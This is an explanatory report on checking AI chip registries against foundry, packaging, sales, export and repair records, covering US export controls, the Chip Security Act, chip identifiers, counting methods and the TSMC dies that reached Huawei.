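# Checking AI chip registries against production, sales and export records

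## What a chip registry is and why it must be checked against other records

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. A chip registry lists individual AI chips. Each entry gives a chip's unique number, owner and location, and changes when the owner sells, moves or scraps the chip. People want such a list mainly because the United States forbids the sale of its most advanced chips to certain buyers, especially in China, and has trouble tracking the chips after they leave the seller.

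A chip registry depends on what people report, and a seller who means to break the rules can leave a chip out or give a false address. The entries therefore need to be compared with records that other people keep for other reasons, such as production counts, invoices and customs declarations. This comparison is called reconciliation, and it continues until every difference is either explained or recorded as unexplained.

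### One chip and its paper trail

By the time an Nvidia H100 chip is installed in a data center, half a dozen or more organizations have recorded something about it, often under different numbers, and none of them has the whole history. Nvidia designs the chip but does not make it. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer (a "foundry"), prints dozens of copies of the circuit on a silicon wafer and logs the wafer's progress through the factory. Each piece cut from the wafer is called a die. A packaging plant joins a good die to its memory, tests the result, and records what passed and what it threw away. Nvidia then invoices a buyer, often a server maker such as Super Micro or Dell, which records which chips went into which machine. A distributor may buy the server and resell it with its own invoice. When the server crosses a border, the exporter files a declaration with one government and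 the importer files another with the other. The data center operator then enters the machine in an inventory. The machine's owner may well be based elsewhere, since many AI companies keep their chips in buildings that other firms run.

### Export controls and diversion

In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of chips that roughly matched or exceeded Nvidia's A100, then the company's standard data center chip, in both computing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the rule. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links for the Chinese market. New rules in October 2023 extended the ban to those chips.

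A licensing policy of January 13, 2026 has since loosened some restrictions, allowing sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips under certain conditions. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, one condition is that exporters certify that they are selling China less than half as many chips of a given model as they have sold in the United States since that model's launch. Nobody can check this without reliable counts of the chips sold in each country.

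Diversion means moving a chip to a user or country its export terms do not allow. An H200 in China is legal if it was sold there under license, but diverted if it was brought in from a neighboring country without one. Diversion can also happen within one country, if the approved user hands the chip to someone else.

### The registry proposals

In a proposal published on October 4, 2023, Grunewald and Aird complained that BIS did not know where exported chips were or who was supposed to own them. They wanted anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips within a foreign country to send BIS a list with each chip's serial number (or some more secure identifier), its model, its end user and the facility meant to house it. BIS staff could keep these records in a database or even a spreadsheet. From 1996, the United States required similar reports after shipments of high-performance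 computers, but that requirement has since lapsed. BIS made about 1,000 checks on end users in 2021, and with a registry, the officials who make such visits would know how many chips, and which ones, they should find.

Later that month, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). It recommended that BIS start with a pilot, and it added a duty to report when chips are resold, destroyed or lost. Without that duty, the registry would record only first sales and become less accurate every month.

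In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a report that the research group Convergence Analysis announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cheng (2024) proposed starting registration earlier, at manufacture. Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US government could register nearly all of them by dealing with two or three companies. Starting at the factory would record every chip before it could be sold, including chips that go missing before export, which a registry starting at export would omit.

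### Where things stand in December 2026

No government appears to run a complete registry of AI chips. The closest effort is the US Chip Security Act, which is not yet law but could be soon. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to the bill tracker WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described reports that the Senate would fold it and two other export-control bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico story relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

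Most of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) concerns "chip security mechanisms" rather than a registry. Exported chips would need such a mechanism within a year of enactment, and the Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms count. The draft lists several: periodic audits or on-site inventories, certifications by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place. The registry is in section 6(c). Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, read the March committee text and points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this section lets Commerce record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip but does not require it to. Rehman wants the record made compulsory, partly because it could help verify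 a future treaty on AI.

The other parts seem to depend on the optional one. An auditor who counts chips in a data center needs an expected total to compare the count with, and a company's certification that its chips are "all accounted for" means little unless someone else knows how many there should be. The Senate bill as introduced in the U.S. Congress would also require license holders to report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place or with the wrong user, but only once they have received such information.

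Industry opposition has centered on the location signals. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could comply. The assurance was not in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The dispute hardly affects a registry, which needs no new hardware or software on the chip.

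Meanwhile, partial substitutes exist in several places:

- **Makers' databases.** Large vendors typically track sales and distribution in what the trade calls product lifecycle management software, as Grunewald and Aird note. Such a system should identify the first buyer, though not necessarily the third. Nvidia also announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, with which customers monitor their chips across data centers. It could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A smuggler has little reason to switch it on.
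- **Warranty databases.** One person involved in a large order told Grunewald and Aird that the only contact with Nvidia afterwards was to replace broken chips. CNAS guesses that about 5% of A100s fail each year in heavy use. Even if every failure led to a claim, then, the maker would hear of about one chip in twenty each year, and the holder of a diverted chip would do well not to send it back.
- **License files.** These name an approved user and location, but only for sales that need a license. In 2023 sellers needed none for many of the countries that Grunewald and Aird thought likely smuggling routes. A license also records a plan, and the chip may not have followed it.

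### The case against a registry

Cost is probably the weakest objection. Grunewald and Aird expect the reporting to occupy about one full-time employee at each exporting company, because the data already exist. CNAS estimates that the government would spend under $1 million on a pilot and about $11 million a year on a full program with inspections, mostly for 33 staff. At the $40,000 per chip that CNAS assumes, a million chips are worth $40 billion, so the program would cost less than 0.03% of their value each year. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts spending under that bill at $12 million over 2026–2031, though the bill need not produce a registry. These sums are small, but they matter to BIS, whose whole budget in 2023 was $191 million.

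Companies may also dislike such centralized monitoring. Grunewald and Aird reply that large firms, rarely individuals, own these chips, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already collects yearly reports on some devices containing radioactive material. This answers concerns about personal privacy reasonably well but does little to address commercial secrecy, which is not among the four objections they discuss. A rival could learn a lot about a cloud company's capacity and plans from a list of who holds how many chips, and where. BIS could keep the list confidential, as it does license applications, but foreign companies would have to trust it to do so.

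The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who found a flaw in an on-chip mechanism might learn the location of chips in sensitive government and military systems, or even disable them. Attackers couldn't disable chips through a plain list, but they could still steal the list. Theft of the IAPS version would do somewhat less damage, since it covers only chips abroad.

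A registry would also need the legal authority to require reports. Convergence Analysis found US precedents for making American organizations report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for making two foreign organizations report a sale between themselves. The United States could try to compel them by widening the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and by cutting off firms that refuse. Convergence Analysis expects substantial pushback from allies. This seems a more serious obstacle than cost, because a registry would be most useful for tracking resales abroad.

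Chips already sold are even harder to cover. CNAS estimated in October 2023 that about a million controlled chips were already abroad, and a registry that begins with new exports omits them all. Grunewald and Aird don't address these chips either. Manufacturers' old sales records could identify the first owners, and the gap should matter less as the chips age. Until then, anyone caught with an unlisted chip can say it predates the registry, and only a dated production record could show otherwise.

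The remaining objection is that the data will be bad because exporters and resellers may forget to report, or lie. Both 2023 reports propose random inspections to address this. BIS would draw chip numbers from the registry at random and ask the owners to produce those chips at short notice. Suppose 10,000 chips out of a million have gone missing. Each draw has a 1% chance of picking a missing chip, so the chance that 229 draws all miss is 0.99 to the power of 229, or about 10%. This means 229 inspections would give 90% confidence of detecting a loss of that size, and about 460 a year would give the same confidence for every six-month period.

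The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only registered chips. An unregistered chip cannot be drawn for inspection, no matter how many inspections BIS makes. Someone has to check a record made outside the registry to learn that the chip exists.

### Four kinds of gap

Reconciliation looks for four kinds of disagreement, and each of them can have an innocent or a guilty cause.

| Gap | Records in conflict | An innocent cause | A guilty cause |
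|---|---|---|---|
| Made but not registered | Packaging plant's output; registry | The chip is still in the vendor's warehouse | A seller kept it off the list so that no inspector would ask for it |
| Registered but never shipped | Registry; vendor's shipping files | The customer canceled after the vendor had made the entry | The chip left under a false description, and the entry hides its absence |
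| Shipped but never received | Export filing; buyer's inventory | The crate is in transit, or the buyer is slow to log deliveries | A distributor or freight company sent it to someone else |
| One serial number in two places | Two owners' inventories | A technician moved the part and nobody closed the old entry | Someone copied a legally held chip's number onto a diverted one |

Suppose a packaging plant reports 10,000 good chips in a quarter and the registry lists 9,400 of them. The vendor can account for 350 in its warehouse and 180 that it scrapped after a late test. That leaves an unexplained difference of 70 chips. Some may have been diverted, but the difference may also come from typing errors or paperwork that hasn't arrived yet.

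Matching totals can also hide errors. If one chip is missing from the registry and another is listed twice, the count still comes out right, so the comparison has to go chip by chip wherever the records allow it. Who wrote the records also matters. Under the IAPS proposal, exporters would fill the registry from their own sales databases, so checking it against their invoices would mostly compare the exporters' data with itself. Agreement with the packaging plant's output or a foreign buyer's inventory is better evidence, because anyone falsifying the registry would need help from someone with different interests.

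Some diversion produces none of these gaps at first. Grunewald and Aird describe a scheme in which a real cloud company, set up as a front, buys chips in bulk, takes delivery, and then sends perhaps 80% of them on to China. The production count, invoice, export filing and delivery record would all agree, because all are accurate up to that point. An inspection might expose the scheme, and so might finding one of the chips' serial numbers in China while the front still lists that chip as its own. This mismatch is the fourth gap, and it can be found only if the serial number is still legible and still belongs to the same piece of silicon.

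## Serial numbers at each stage, from die to server rack

The foundry tracks the die, Nvidia puts its own serial number on the circuit board, and the server maker numbers the whole machine. Two accurate records can therefore describe the same chip without sharing an identifying number.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | Location | How people read it | How hard it is to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
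| ECID (electronic chip ID) | Foundry or chip designer, during wafer testing | Fuses inside the die | Test port on the circuit board | Very hard |
| Package marking | Packaging plant | Surface of the finished chip | Eye or camera, with the cooling plate off | Easy |
| Module or board serial | Nvidia | Printed label and the board's electronics | Label, bar code or software query | Easy on the label, harder in the electronics |
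| Server serial | Server maker | Printed label and a field on the main circuit board | Label or management software | Easy for an administrator |
| Rack serial | Nvidia, the server maker or both | The rack, with a copy that its machines can report | Label or software query | Easy on a label, unclear for the electronic copy |

### The die and its package

An ECID typically consists of the wafer lot (a batch of wafers that go through the factory together), the wafer's number within the lot, and the die's position on the wafer. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes one of the company's chips, which uses ten bits for the lower part of the lot number, six for the wafer number, and sixteen for the die's two coordinates. Manufacturers wanted ECIDs for quality control. When a chip fails a late test, engineers can trace the fault to a spot on a particular wafer, as Electronic Products &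 Technology (2017) explains in an article on the 2013 ECID standard. A basic ECID doesn't include the chip's buyer or destination.

Test equipment burns the die's serial number, or ECID, into one-time fuses while the die is still part of the wafer. An inspector can read it through four or five pins on the circuit board without opening the package, according to the blogger nacicankaya in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. The blogger infers from industry practice that all of TSMC's AI chips have an ECID or something equivalent, and that TSMC keeps an archive of these numbers. This inference is very likely correct.

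Sources disagree about how secure an ECID is. nacicankaya considers it very hard to alter, because nobody can restore a blown fuse, and rebuilding the circuit would mean removing the package and working on the bare silicon with an ion beam. Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* calls ECIDs inadequate for security because people can duplicate or tamper with them. Their security depends partly on the attack. Fuses change in only one direction, so if a blown fuse stands for 1, someone able to blow more of them could turn wafer 5 (binary 00101) into wafer 7 (00111) but not into wafer 4 (00100). Unless the designer added a check code or locked the fuses, the altered number might match another chip's real one.

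Someone could fake an ECID without altering the fuses, because the test port returns a plain number and a device wired between the chip and the reader could return a different one. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) describes a stronger identifier, the physically unclonable function, which derives a fingerprint from the random variations that manufacturing leaves in every chip. The plain ECID is probably good enough for an AI chip registry in most cases, because a smuggler usually has a genuine chip with a genuine number and would need to fake the reading at every inspection.

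Manufacturers have long put dot-matrix codes on package lids, and the industry association SEMI has a standard, T19, for marks that identify individual devices. A camera can read such a mark with the power off, which is useful in a factory. But the mark is much weaker evidence of identity than the ECID, because a counterfeiter can remove it and print another. Comparing the mark with the ECID is one way to catch this.

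Reading the mark in a working data center is also laborious, and an inspector could hardly do it for hundreds of chips. Lenovo's *Remove a rear H100/H200 GPU* (Nvidia calls its AI chips GPUs, or graphics processing units) requires two people and a lift that can support 400 pounds. They have to take out the fan cage, the processors and the power assembly, unscrew the chip's cooling plate, and wipe off the heat-conducting material.

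Matching a die's number to its package's number requires a record from the packaging plant. An H100 has one processor die, while Nvidia's later Blackwell chips have two, so a single Blackwell package should correspond to two ECIDs. SEMI has another standard, T23, for tracing a device from manufacture to the final system. Huntley, describing the draft, notes that the packaging plant may not know what each die does and that the chip designer may not want it to know. The foundry therefore reports directly to the designer. In practice, this would make Nvidia the only company able to connect all the early numbers for its own chips. SEMI presents its standards as a solution to companies' past unwillingness to share device information, but a common format does not require anyone to share it.

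### Boards, servers and racks

The number most people call the chip's serial number belongs to the circuit board that holds the chip. In large servers this board is a removable module, and eight modules plug into a bigger baseboard. A guide from Nvidia (2023) shows the number on a sticker with a bar code. An administrator can also read it with nvidia-smi, a program that comes with Nvidia's driver, or through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the server. Some servers have no such controller, and some controllers cannot list the number.

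Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi describes the serial as globally unique, immutable and identical to the printed one. The program also returns a UUID (universally unique identifier), which appears on no label, and a 64-bit "per device identifier." The manual does not equate either with the ECID. A registry would benefit from recording both the serial and the UUID, because someone holding a boxed module can read only the label, while a data center's software may track its chips by UUID alone. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU* accepts either number for finding a broken part but recommends the serial because it is easier to search for.

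Several GPUs on one board may share a board serial, according to Arch Linux's copy of the *nvidia-smi* manual, so one serial does not always mean one chip. Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards seem to return no serial to software, judging by outputs that a contributor collected in the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*. In another thread, *How to use the command display all serial number*, a Cisco customer complained in 2020 that the server's management software gave a different serial from the one Nvidia knew, and that nvidia-smi returned the same number as the management software. These forum reports are anecdotes, and the second is six years old, but an auditor who met such a mismatch would mistake one chip with two serials for a missing chip and an unregistered one.

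The server serial is easier to change. Lenovo prints it on a label and stores it in a field on the server's main circuit board. When that board breaks, the replacement needs the old number, so Lenovo's *Update the Vital Product Data (VPD)* gives a one-line command to enter any serial of eight to ten characters. The command needs no management password when run on the server itself. A server serial read by software is therefore only the last one somebody entered. A matching printed label adds a little confidence, though people can replace labels too.

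For racks, a single query can return the board and location numbers. Lenovo's *GPU problems* reproduces one from March 30, 2026, for a chip in a GB300 NVL72, a rack that Nvidia designed to work as one large computer. The output includes the board serial, the UUID, the serial of the surrounding chassis, and the chip's slot and tray. Nvidia's switch manual shows that the rack's network switches can also report a chassis serial and position. An auditor could use these readings to reconstruct much of a rack's contents without opening it. But the owner runs the query and could edit the resulting text file before sending it in.

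The chassis serial in this example has 13 digits, too many for the Lenovo server format. Lenovo also has customers enter a serial number to look up a rack's parts, according to its *Installation Guidelines*. One rack may therefore have two serials, one in Nvidia's style and one in Lenovo's, and an invoice could list either.

### The parent–child table

A parent–child table connects these numbers. Each row links an object (the child) to the larger one that contains it (the parent): a die to a package, a package to a module, a module to a server, or a server to a rack. *ICtoken* (2024), a proposal for tracking chips on a blockchain, describes a simple version with two lists, one of the chips on each circuit board and one of the boards in each device. Before adding a link, the software checks that the chips are registered and not defective, and verifies the transfer from the previous owner.

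The software also checks that a chip does not already have a board. This makes sense on a production line, where it stops two factories from listing the same part. Applied to repairs, though, the same check would reject a working chip that a technician had moved to a new board. A registry that runs for years needs to let links end, so each row should have at least six fields:

- the child's identifier
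- the parent's identifier
- the type of event, such as assembly, repair, resale or scrapping
- the start date
- the end date, blank while the link lasts
- the party reporting the event

To find a module on a given day, an auditor looks for the one row that started on or before that day and had not yet ended. If there are two such rows, the module appears to be in two places, and if there are none, its location is missing from the table. The last field matters when reports conflict, since a server maker knows what it installed in the factory but not what a technician changed a year later.

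Errors add up over the four links between a die and its rack. If each link is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is correct about 96% of the time (0.99^4). These figures are illustrative, but they suggest starting with the module serial where possible and using the ECID for disputed cases.

### A warranty repair

Suppose a server maker ships server S1 with eight modules, M1 to M8, in January 2026. The vendor has a spare, M9, in its warehouse. The table looks like this:

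| Child | Parent | Event | Start | End | Reporting party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1–M8 (one row each) | S1 | Assembly | Jan 15 | | Server maker |
| M9 | None (vendor's stock) | Production | Apr 2 | | Vendor |

M5 fails in June. On June 10 a technician takes it out, installs M9 and sends M5 back under warranty. The technician closes two rows and opens two new ones:

| Child | Parent | Event | Start | End | Reporting party |
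|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1–M4, M6–M8 (one row each) | S1 | Assembly | Jan 15 | | Server maker |
| M5 | S1 | Assembly | Jan 15 | June 10 | Server maker; technician for end date |
| M5 | None (returned to vendor) | Warranty return | June 10 | | Technician |
| M9 | None (vendor's stock) | Production | Apr 2 | June 10 | Vendor; technician for end date |
| M9 | S1 | Warranty replacement | June 10 | | Technician |

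If the technician forgets to file the form, the first table stays in force and can cause several false alarms, even though no chip has gone anywhere it shouldn't. An inspector who visits in July finds the expected eight modules, but M5 is missing and M9 is in a server when it should be in a warehouse. It looks as if the owner has sold M5 and used M9 to hide the sale. If the vendor then repairs M5 and ships it to a different customer, M5 will appear in two servers, just as it would if someone had copied its serial number.

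The vendor's return records can show whether a chip was replaced under warranty. For its own DGX GB200 systems, Nvidia requires customers to get an authorization number for every return and to use only replacements that Nvidia supplies. The parts that customers can order and replace themselves include power supplies and storage drives, but not AI chips. Nvidia should therefore have records of both M5 and M9, and an owner's claim of a warranty return fails if Nvidia has no record of it. If chips failed at the 5% annual rate that CNAS guessed for heavily used A100s, a registry of a million chips would have to record about 50,000 swaps each year.

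The word "replaced" is also ambiguous. In Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard*, the technician moves the eight GPU modules from the old baseboard to the new one, so the chips stay and only their parent baseboard changes. In Dell's procedure for an A100 baseboard, the technician removes the old board with its GPUs still attached. Both jobs could appear in a service log as "baseboard replaced," although only the second moves AI chips out of the building.

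A single repair can move more chips in a GB300 rack. In Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, the technician removes the whole failed tray, which holds four AI chips, and packs it for return. Before shipping, the technician drains the coolant, fills the tray with nitrogen and attaches a tag with the date, a name, the pressure and the coolant type. The tag's required details do not include the four chips' serial numbers. Adding them would take little effort, since the technician already fills in the tag.

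A chip's position in a server can't substitute for its serial number, because different tools can number the same position differently. On Lenovo's H100 server, the chip in socket 5 is module 5 in nvidia-smi but slot 17 in the management controller. After a swap, "the chip in slot 17" would also refer to a different chip.

### What counts as one chip

Records also differ in what they count. Lenovo Press lists 18 compute trays in a GB300 NVL72, each with four AI chips and two Grace processors, the general-purpose chips that run alongside them. There are also nine trays of network switches. Each AI chip consists of two dies. A shipment of ten racks therefore has at least six correct totals:

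| Unit | One rack | Ten racks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Racks | 1 | 10 |
| Compute trays | 18 | 180 |
| All compute and switch trays | 27 | 270 |
| AI chips | 72 | 720 |
| AI chips and Grace processors | 108 | 1,080 |
| Dies in the AI chips | 144 | 1,440 |

The foundry's 1,440 dies match the vendor's 720 chips because each chip contains two dies, but someone who didn't know this might conclude that half the chips had vanished. The model number makes the conversion easy, since this model has two dies per chip, four chips per compute tray and 18 trays per rack. Without the model number, 1,440 dies could also be 1,440 H100s, which have one die each. The word "rack" doesn't fix the number of chips either, since the example in Nvidia's switch manual comes from an NVL36, a version with half as many AI chips. Server makers also add their own model numbers. Gigabyte (2026) gives the compute trays in its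 GB300 rack a separate model number, so an invoice might list 18 trays or one rack.

Nvidia has changed what it counts when it names its racks. In March 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang announced that the next generation of racks, Vera Rubin, would be called NVL144. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap* explains that Huang had decided to count dies, and that the rack would not have twice as many chips. By January 2026 Nvidia was using NVL72 for Vera Rubin, as Lockwood observed in online notes on the hardware, and in March HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) confirmed the return to counting packages. A 2025 planning document for an NVL144 and a 2026 invoice for an NVL72 may thus refer to the same machine, and an auditor who read both numbers as chip counts would wrongly conclude that 72 chips were missing from every rack.

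Software can make one chip look like several. Nvidia's drivers let an administrator divide a GPU into separate "instances" that different users can rent, each with its own index within the parent GPU. A cloud company that lists instances in its inventory could report more GPUs than it has bought. Counting distinct board serial numbers would usually correct the total, except on boards where several GPUs share a serial number.

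## Counting chips at the foundry and the packaging plant

A complete registry would list every AI chip that a packaging plant has finished, so the production count sets the total that the registry should reach. To account for chips that are still in the vendor's warehouse or have gone to scrap, an auditor can draw up a balance for a period such as a quarter:

*unexplained difference = opening stock + good chips finished − shipped − recorded scrap − closing stock*

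"Good chips finished" means chips that passed their last test at the packaging plant. Chips that failed earlier never enter the balance, so subtracting them as scrap would be a mistake. "Recorded scrap" covers only finished chips destroyed later, for instance after damage in the warehouse. The auditor deducts chips that customers return from the shipments.

A positive result means chips have left the stock without a record. A negative result means the vendor has shipped or stored more chips than the plant reported making. This is probably a counting error, but it could also come from unreported production.

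### From wafers to finished chips

Suppose a vendor orders a chip with one die, like the H100. The figures are illustrative:

| Stage | What happens | Number left |
|---|---|---:|
| Wafers started | | 20,400 |
| Wafers finished | 400 break or fail inspection | 20,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 50 per wafer | 1,000,000 |
| Good dies | 70% pass the wafer test (die yield) | 700,000 |
| Finished chips | 95% survive packaging and the final test (packaging yield) | 665,000 |

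The vendor started the quarter with 40,000 finished chips in stock and ended it with 63,300. During the quarter it added 665,000, shipped 640,000 and scrapped 1,500. The balance is 40,000 + 665,000 − 640,000 − 1,500 − 63,300 = 200, so the vendor has 200 chips to explain.

An outsider who knew only the number of wafers would have to guess the yields, which chip companies tend to keep secret. On a million dies, an error of one percentage point in die yield is 10,000 dies, or 9,500 finished chips after packaging losses. An outsider who guessed 71% would conclude that 9,700 chips were missing, and one who guessed 69% would find a surplus of 9,300. At the $40,000 per chip that CNAS assumed, 9,500 chips are worth $380 million. If the outsider knew only that die yield was between 65% and 75% and packaging yield between 92% and 98%, output could be anywhere from 598,000 to 735,000 chips. Such estimates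 can help in judging a country's total computing power, but they are far too coarse for finding 200 missing chips.

TSMC's public figures are even less detailed. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC gives total shipments of 15.0 million "12-inch equivalent" wafers, covering 12,682 products for 534 customers. Some of its factories use smaller wafers, which the total converts to 12-inch equivalents. A wafer may hold a few dozen large AI dies or thousands of small dies, so nobody could work out the number of H100s from the total.

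One weakness of counts is that the plant's staff decide which parts failed. In the example, 300,000 dies and 35,000 packaged chips failed a test. A dishonest manager could mark a few thousand good chips as failures and sell them, and the balance would still be 200 because it would never have included those chips. Recording each failed part's number and having someone from outside the plant watch its destruction would address this. If a die recorded as destroyed later turned up in a working server, its number would be evidence of the fraud.

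### What blurs the count

Even an honest plant will produce totals that seem to conflict, for reasons that have nothing to do with theft:

| Event | Effect on the totals | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A chip fails a test, then passes a repeat | The chip appears once as a failure and once as a good chip | Latest result for each chip |
| The vendor sells a partly faulty chip as a lower model | One product seems short and another has too many | Model assigned at the final test |
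| The plant makes engineering samples for early trials | Working chips leave without an invoice | Log of samples and recipients |
| The plant reworks a chip | The chip passes the exit count twice | Package number at each pass |
| Good dies wait in stock before packaging | The foundry's total runs ahead of the packaging plant's | Stock count of unpackaged dies |

Dies in stock can create the largest of these differences. If the packaging plant in the example used only 650,000 of the 700,000 good dies, it would finish 617,500 chips instead of 665,000. An auditor who forgot about the stock would report 47,500 missing chips. To avoid this, the auditor needs a second balance just for dies: opening stock, plus good dies made, minus dies sent to packaging, minus scrap, minus closing stock. This balance is also useful for security, because unpackaged dies are easy to move. At 35 good dies per wafer,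 50,000 dies would be about 1,430 uncut wafers, which would fit in 58 standard 25-wafer boxes.

A foundry counts dies by design, but the vendor may sell one design as several products. A foundry's total for the H100 die, for example, could cover both H100s and H800s, so an auditor would have to add the counts for both products before comparing them with that total. Chips with two dies also complicate the comparison, because each package that fails wastes two good dies.

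### TSMC's probable archive and a way to protect it

A permanent list of individual dies would make most of these problems easier to solve. The blogger nacicankaya infers that TSMC keeps such a list, an archive of ECIDs, but cites no statement from TSMC that the archive exists or that it covers every AI die.

nacicankaya's concern is that an insider could alter the archive to help smugglers. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets about the company's 2-nanometer process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from TSMC's screens. This is fairly weak evidence of a tampering risk, since someone can photograph a screen without having permission to change anything in the database. Still, 3,000 AI chips are worth about $120 million, which is a considerable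 motive for deleting 3,000 rows, and the proposed precaution costs almost nothing.

The precaution is a Merkle tree, a method of reducing a long list to one short code that serves as its fingerprint. TSMC would proceed as follows:

1. Run each die number through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a code of fixed length. Changing one digit of the input produces a completely different code.
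2. Join the codes in pairs and hash each pair, which halves the number of codes.
3. Repeat until only one code, the root, is left.
4. Publish the root, and publish a new one each time a batch of dies joins the list.

The list stays private. If a dispute arose years later, an inspector with clearance could ask TSMC for the list, recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. To check a single die, the inspector would need only that die's entry and one neighboring code from each level of the tree. For a million dies that is 20 codes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, has used this method for more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

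TSMC should probably add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Die numbers follow a pattern, and the Texas Instruments version has only 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities. An ordinary computer could hash all of them fairly quickly, so anyone who received a neighboring code during an inspection could work out which die it belonged to.

A matching root proves that nobody has changed the list since TSMC published the root. If someone had added or removed a die or changed a die's number, the recalculated root would be different. The root can't restore a deleted entry, so TSMC would still need backups.

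The root also can't prove that the original list was complete. nacicankaya considers this worry contrived, because somebody would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and to pressure TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. That seems right for dies made several years ago, and it is a good argument for publishing a root soon. It is less convincing for future batches. Anyone who keeps dies off next year's list will know what the list is for, and the root will be computed from the incomplete list. Catching the omission would require an independent count, such as the packaging plant's record of dies received.

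The root also doesn't give a total. nacicankaya suggests keeping the size of each batch undisclosed, which protects commercial secrets but leaves outsiders with no total to compare with a registry. Officials would need to know the batch sizes too, and even then they would have only an upper limit on the number of working chips, since some of the listed dies will fail during or after packaging.

The root also doesn't show where the chips went, which nacicankaya calls the harder question. Zhang and Guin suggested in a 2019 paper that each company in the supply chain sign a die's number when passing it on. This would create a good record of who took delivery, but a front company could sign as easily as an honest one.

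### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made millions of dies for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo that ended up with Huawei, a Chinese technology company under a strict US export ban since 2020. According to a letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million of wafers as if they were for its own products and then diverted them.

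The case came to light in October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. The die reportedly matched one that Sophgo had ordered. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the United States and Taiwan, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, which cites Reuters. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. TrendForce (2024) cites industry sources who said that Huawei used firms like Sophgo to order the chips and bring them to China, where they were separated and packaged. A year later, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

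Outsiders disagree about how many dies Huawei got. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. A secondhand account on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC attributes a figure of about 2.9 million to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. A separate SemiAnalysis article refers to "thousands of leading edge wafers" obtained through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms. Even at 100 good dies per wafer, 2 million dies would take 20,000 wafers, so "thousands" is probably an understatement. TSMC could presumably determine the number from its own invoices.

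The number of finished processors is even less certain. Each Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so 2 million dies could make at most a million processors. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, drawing on the CSIS report, gives about 750,000, which implies that Huawei would lose a quarter of the potential processors in packaging. A loss rate five percentage points higher or lower would change the total by 50,000 processors.

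Another think tank's report, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), estimates that the dies gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s, and notes that this far exceeds even the highest estimates of smuggled chips. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the figure of 750,000 processors, because each would have to be a third more powerful than an H100, and RAND describes the chips as about four years behind the best American ones. RAND may have started from a larger number of dies or ignored the packaging losses. On any of these figures, the diversion was very large.

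None of these accounts suggests that TSMC miscounted. Its production balance could have been zero, because Sophgo ordered the dies and took delivery of them. The declared customer was wrong, and a Merkle tree would have preserved that error. A registry that began at the packaging plant would not have caught the error either, because the dies left TSMC unpackaged and Huawei had no reason to register the finished processors.

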